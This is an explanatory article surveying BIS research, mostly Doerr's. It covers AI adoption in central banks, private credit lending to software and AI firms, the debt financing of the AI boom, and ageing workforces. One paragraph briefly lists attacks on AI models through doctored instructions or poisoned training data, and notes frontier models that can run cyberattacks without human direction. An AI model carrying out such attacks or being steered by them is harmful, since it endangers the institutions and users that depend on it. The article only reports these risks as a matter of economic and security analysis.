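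If the gap does last, the authors expect it to widen pay differences, because men would gain more from a technology that raises productivity. Differences in occupation could also widen the pay gap, regardless of who uses the tools. *Pre-AI sorting, post-AI inequality* (2026), a study of Swedish data, found that women are overrepresented in the occupations that generative AI is likely to affect most. Its simulations suggest that this could widen the wage gap, but they rest on assumed rather than observed changes in pay.

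### AI inside central banks

Doerr had studied central banks' own use of these tools before generative AI became popular. In 2021 he, Gambacorta and José María Serena wrote a working paper on big data and machine learning in central banking. He returned to the subject in a BIS Bulletin of January 2024, *Artificial intelligence in central banking*, written with Douglas Araujo, Gambacorta and Bruno Tissot. An accompanying BIS podcast described central banks as early adopters of AI and machine learning.

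Central banks use artificial intelligence to compile statistics, analyse the economy, supervise banks and oversee payments. One promising use is "nowcasting", or estimating the present state of the economy before official figures arrive. A language model can sort news or company reports by topic and turn their tone into an index, which economists can use to estimate consumer demand or the risk of a recession.

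AI is less useful on its own for predicting financial crises, which Doerr studied at the start of his career. The BIS chapter explains that crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has few past cases to learn from. Artificial data do not solve the problem, because researchers can generate them only from processes they already understand. Central banks also struggle to match private-sector salaries for data scientists. If they buy models, they depend on a few companies and know less about how the models work, but building their own is expensive. The chapter recommends that they share data, tools and trained models.

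In January 2024 Doerr and five co-authors surveyed cyber security experts at central banks about generative AI. Most expected more benefits than risks (three-quarters, according to Banking Exchange's *BIS Urges Central Banks to Keep Pace with AI*). They hoped AI would automate routine work and detect threats faster, and expected human experts to remain important. The main security dangers that the BIS chapter described a few months later included more convincing phishing emails, imitated voices, AI help with writing malicious software, and attacks on AI models through doctored instructions or training data.

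By September 2026 attackers had much more powerful tools. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, describes frontier models that can find critical weaknesses in software, write programs to exploit them and carry out multi-step attacks, all without human direction. Sophisticated attacks therefore take less time, money and expertise than before. The same abilities help defenders find and repair weaknesses sooner, so there is still some basis for the hopes of 2024. But the respondents were assessing a technology that mostly assisted human hackers, so their optimism is weak evidence about models that can attack on their own.

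Central banks are still working out how to use AI themselves. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a BIS report of October 2026, describes growing interest in AI across a wide range of their activities. Doerr's colleagues wrote it, as they did the September paper.

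## Private credit, the financing of AI and ageing workforces, 2025 and 2026

Companies that build AI have begun to borrow heavily to pay for data centres, chips and power supplies. Some of the money comes from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with companies and usually hold the loans until repayment. Doerr was already studying these funds as competitors of banks, the subject of his early research.

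### Why lending moves from banks to funds

Private credit funds managed about $100 billion in 2010 and more than $2 trillion by 2025. Most of their money comes from pension funds, insurers and other institutions that agree to leave it in place for five to eight years, roughly as long as the loans last. The funds therefore face less risk of a run than a bank, whose depositors can withdraw at any time. Their typical borrowers are small or medium-sized firms with a lot of debt and little property to offer as security.

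Avalos, Doerr and Pinter (2025), in *The global drivers of private credit*, tested four possible reasons for this growth. Low interest rates may have pushed investors to look for higher returns and squeezed banks' profits. Weak banking systems may have left borrowers unserved, and stricter regulation may have made banks avoid risky firms, as Doerr's study of stress tests had suggested. Companies had also taken on more debt, which funds tolerate better than banks do. The authors used quarterly data on new loans in 45 countries from 2010 to 2019 to estimate how lending varied with each factor, holding the others constant.

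| Change of one standard deviation | Associated rise in new private credit |
|---|---|
| Central bank's interest rate lower by 4.14 percentage points | about 12% |
| Index of financial institutions lower by 0.17 (on a scale from 0 to 1) | about 33% |
| Stricter bank regulation | about 7% |
| More corporate debt | about 7% |

The largest estimate is hard to interpret. The index combines the size, reach and efficiency of a country's banks and other financial institutions, and varies mainly between countries. The authors conclude that countries with weaker institutions have more private credit. But their regression gives each country its own constant, which removes lasting differences between countries, so the estimate should reflect smaller changes within each country over time. A change of 0.17 is about half the gap between advanced and emerging economies, probably far more than most countries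 would see in a decade.

The United States accounts for over 87 per cent of private credit but is only one of the 45 countries, so the authors also studied it separately. The number of loans and their price tend to rise together when borrowers want more credit, but when lenders offer more, the number rises and the price falls. From this difference, the authors inferred that the main force was demand from borrowers before the 2008 financial crisis and supply from funds from 2010.

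Cheaper funding could explain the extra supply. Most funds disclose little, so the authors turned to business development companies (BDCs), which make up about a fifth of the US market and publish accounts. They compared 55 BDCs with 11 banks, using the standard formula:

cost of capital = share of debt × cost of debt + share of equity × cost of equity

Before the crisis, capital cost BDCs about 2 percentage points more than it cost banks. This gap had largely closed by 2019. BDCs' cost of equity fell relative to that of banks, which narrowed the gap by almost 1 point. BDCs also raised their debt from about 0.4 times equity to more than 1 times equity, which narrowed it by about 1.5 points because debt is cheaper than equity.

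The calculation for debt holds the cost of equity fixed. In theory, shareholders in a more indebted company face more risk and demand a higher return, which should cancel much of the saving. The authors suggest that the economic recovery may have let BDCs borrow more without alarming investors, but they leave the question open. BDCs also kept growing quickly after 2020, even though their costs relative to banks stayed the same, so some of their growth may come from serving firms that banks neglect.

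Economists disagree about how much regulation contributed to the growth of private credit. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2024), Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein found that the median BDC had a risk-based capital ratio of about 36 per cent, far above what banks are required to hold. This suggests that capital requirements did not drive lending out of banks, since the new lenders should then have operated with less capital than banks. Other kinds of regulation may still have contributed, and the small effect that Avalos and his co-authors found covers disclosure rules and supervisors' powers as well as capital.

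The Liquidity Coverage Ratio requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. A bank that puts more money into such assets has less to lend, which could leave more business for private credit funds. Doerr examines this link in *Bank Liquidity Regulation and the Growth of Private Credit* (2026), one of six working papers and Bulletins that EconPapers lists for him that year.

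The rule may also help banks compete. In *Liquidity regulation and bank funding costs* (2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou found that US banks more affected by the rule saw a steeper fall in what they paid to borrow from money market funds, which suggests that creditors charge safer banks less. The effect on lending therefore depends on whether this saving outweighs the cost of holding more liquid assets. A wider assessment would also have to include the rule's benefits in a crisis. Most of the theoretical work that Doerr and Mathias Drehmann reviewed in *The liquidity coverage ratio a decade on* (2026) concerns fire sales, in which banks short of cash sell assets cheaply and drag down prices for everyone else. According to this work, the rule can leave society better off.

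### Software loans and the threat from AI

Private credit funds specialise heavily by industry. On a scale where 1 means that a lender makes all its loans to one industry, US funds average 0.74, compared with 0.2 for banks in the syndicated loan market. Specialists may know their borrowers better, but they are more exposed if their industry does badly.

Doerr, Eren, Krohn and Todorov found in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) that loans to firms selling software by subscription had grown from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion by the end of 2025, or 19 per cent of all direct loans. Subscriptions bring in steady income, which suits funds that lend against a company's cash flow. AI threatens this income because customers may use an AI tool instead, or buy from a new competitor that used AI to write its software cheaply. Shareholders seemed to notice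 this threat, as BDCs with many software loans performed about 5 percentage points worse from October 2025 than those with few. Doerr also published a longer article, *Financing the digital economy: the role of private credit*, in the *BIS Quarterly Review* in 2026.

### From cash to debt

*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS Bulletin published in January by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, examines how AI firms pay for their investments, including by borrowing. By mid-2025, US spending on data centres and on factories for chips and other IT equipment had reached about 1 per cent of GDP. This spending had added an average of 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over three years, although imports of equipment make the true contribution smaller. Official statistics count the construction of data centres but not the equipment inside them, so the authors used a rule of thumb that the equipment costs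 three times as much as the building.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle lead the boom. They used to carry much less debt than other companies because their profits covered their investments. Their capital spending has since risen above their free cash flow, which the authors present as a sign that the old approach is reaching its limits. The comparison is easy to misread because free cash flow already excludes capital spending:

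free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital spending

If capital spending exceeds free cash flow, it takes up more than half of operating cash flow. The companies run short of cash only when free cash flow turns negative or leaves too little for dividends and other commitments, so some of the borrowing is a choice. Debt spreads the cost of a data centre over its useful life, while issuing new shares dilutes existing owners. The five companies added about $350 billion of debt in five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*.

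Private credit to AI firms has grown from near zero to over $200 billion, and from less than 1 per cent of all private credit loans to almost 8 per cent. About a fifth of funds lend to such firms, and loans to them make up about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending. The authors define AI firms as those that the data provider PitchBook classes under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. This includes both companies that rent computing power and those that build data centres, so the $200 billion does not measure how much private credit has gone into construction.

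The Bulletin estimates that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, based on growth of 50 to 300 per cent in AI investment. The lower figure follows from this, but the upper one does not:

- growth of 50 per cent: $200 billion × 1.5 = $300 billion
- growth of 300 per cent: $200 billion × 4 = $800 billion

Lending of $600 billion would be 300 per cent of today's level, an increase of 200 per cent, so the authors may have confused the two figures. They expect annual spending on data centres to rise from 0.5 per cent of GDP to between 0.8 and 1.3 per cent. If private credit grew in proportion, it would reach about $320 billion to $520 billion, a narrower range. But the Bulletin's main argument is that debt will pay for a growing share of investment. If so, lending should grow faster than investment, and even $600 billion could be too low.

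### Can lenders and shareholders both be right?

The authors found that funds lend to AI firms on much the same terms as to other borrowers, apart from the size of the loans. The spread in the table is the difference between the interest rate charged and a market reference rate.

| Average terms | AI-related loans | Other loans |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $169 million | $90 million |
| Share secured by collateral | 46% | 48% |
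| Maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Spread | 6.2 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |

The spreads imply that lenders consider AI firms about as risky as other borrowers, while share prices imply that AI firms will earn exceptional profits. Aldasoro and his co-authors conclude that either lenders underestimate the risks or shareholders overestimate future earnings.

Both prices could be right, however, because a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest, while shareholders keep everything above that. Suppose two companies each owe $50 million. The first has a 95 per cent chance of being worth $120 million and a 5 per cent chance of being worth $25 million. The second has the same 5 per cent chance of being worth $25 million, a 75 per cent chance of being worth $80 million and a 20 per cent chance of being worth $500 million. Leaving interest aside, lenders to either company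 have a 5 per cent chance of losing half their money, so they should charge both the same. But the expected value of the shares after repaying the debt is $66.5 million in the first company and $112.5 million in the second.

This works only if AI increases the chance of a huge success without increasing the chance of failure. New technologies often increase both, in which case lenders should charge more. Lenders could also protect themselves by lending less relative to a company's value. The authors found that the spreads remained similar after controlling for features such as a loan's size and collateral and a borrower's age and location, but these features reveal little about the borrower's existing debt.

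The two prices also apply largely to different companies, since the high share prices are for listed companies, especially the largest, while private credit goes mostly to smaller firms. A fund could price a loan to a mid-sized cloud company correctly even if stock investors have mispriced Microsoft. The comparison is therefore a reason to look more closely at AI loans, but weak evidence that anyone has mispriced them.

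Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, found a similar puzzle in BDCs' loans to software firms, which carry about the same spreads as other loans despite the threat from AI. They suggest that BDCs may pick equally safe borrowers in every industry, or that competition may have made them careless. Less than 1 per cent of the software loans were behind on payments, but some borrowers can pay interest by taking on more debt, which delays signs of trouble. About 60 per cent of the lending goes to firms that borrow from seven or more BDCs, so one borrower's failure could hurt many lenders.

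### How dangerous is the boom?

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to the economy and the financial system moderate. AI investment was about 1 per cent of GDP, similar to the US shale boom of the 2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dotcom boom. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

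A boom's size is a poor guide to the damage when it ends, though. Growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average in the year after past booms ended, and it slowed most after the dotcom boom, which was small. That average comes from only six booms, and other events, such as changes in interest rates, may have caused part of the slowdown. The AI figure also describes a boom still under way, whereas the others had ended. The authors warn that a fall in share prices or hidden debt could make an AI bust worse than the earlier ones. Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* led with the hidden debt and reported that the authors saw more risk than previously thought, a stronger claim than the Bulletin's own conclusion.

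BIS economists were more worried in later work in 2026. In March, Eren, Krohn and Todorov explained in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* how large technology companies keep most of the debt for new data centres off their balance sheets. A separate company, often a joint venture with private credit firms, borrows money and builds a data centre. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the debt. Its rent repays the lenders, so the lease commits it to years of payments much as a loan would. The authors call this "shadow borrowing". They also found that the cost of insuring the technology companies' bonds against default had risen, especially for companies with lower credit ratings, so some debt investors were pricing in more risk.

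*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper from July, explains why companies might invest too much even if each behaves rationally. When a few winners will take most of the market, a company that spends more improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances. In a textbook version, five companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each spends $16 billion, so they spend $80 billion in total competing for a prize that would have existed anyway. Computing power is useful in its own right, so the waste in AI should be smaller. In the paper's model, which is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or three times if demand responds less to price.

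This working paper ranks the AI boom among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history, whereas the January Bulletin found it unremarkable. The findings differ partly because the Bulletin's largest examples were property and mining booms abroad, and partly because AI spending had continued to rise. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its *Annual Economic Report*, cites estimates that AI investment added about 1 percentage point to US growth in 2025, and names the sustainability of that investment as one of the main risks to the world economy.

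The annual report, published in June, also drew attention to circular financing. As Quartz described it, chipmakers and large technology companies buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing power from them. Because the seller partly funds its customer's purchases, its sales may overstate demand from people who use AI. If the developer fails, the seller loses both its investment and its customer. The companies often disclose little about these deals, and more than one lender may be relying on the same asset as security.

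Disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to "a protracted investment bust", according to the passage Fortune (2026) quoted. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reported that the disruption to credit could be comparable to that of 2008. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) noted that losses would also reach investors abroad because US shares make up so much of the world's stock markets. These warnings do not include probabilities. The European Central Bank (2026) considered private credit currently unlikely to destabilise the financial system by itself, but recommended watching its role in AI.

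### Ageing workforces

Doerr had studied how ageing populations affect the risks banks take. *Old workers, young machines*, a BIS Bulletin of September 2026, examines how they affect the supply of labour and whether AI and robots could make up for this. The BIS credits the Bulletin to Daniel Rees, and EconPapers also lists it among Doerr's works.

According to the Bulletin, AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an ageing workforce, but this depends on which industries are ageing. Machines can most easily replace people in industries with younger workforces, such as finance. Agriculture and health care employ many people and have older workforces, but less of their work can be automated. This fits the industry rankings in the 2024 exposure index.

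National averages can hide this mismatch. If 1,000 nurses retire and AI does the work of 1,000 bank clerks, the country has lost no capacity overall, but its hospitals are 1,000 nurses short. Some clerks might retrain, and hospitals could raise pay to attract them, but both take time and money. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, a study by André and Schief for the OECD, looked at individual workers instead of industries and also found that younger workers are more exposed to automation. Younger workers have more years left to benefit from retraining, so the mismatch may shrink over time. AI could also ease the shortage without replacing anyone, for example by taking over paperwork so that each nurse can care for more patients.
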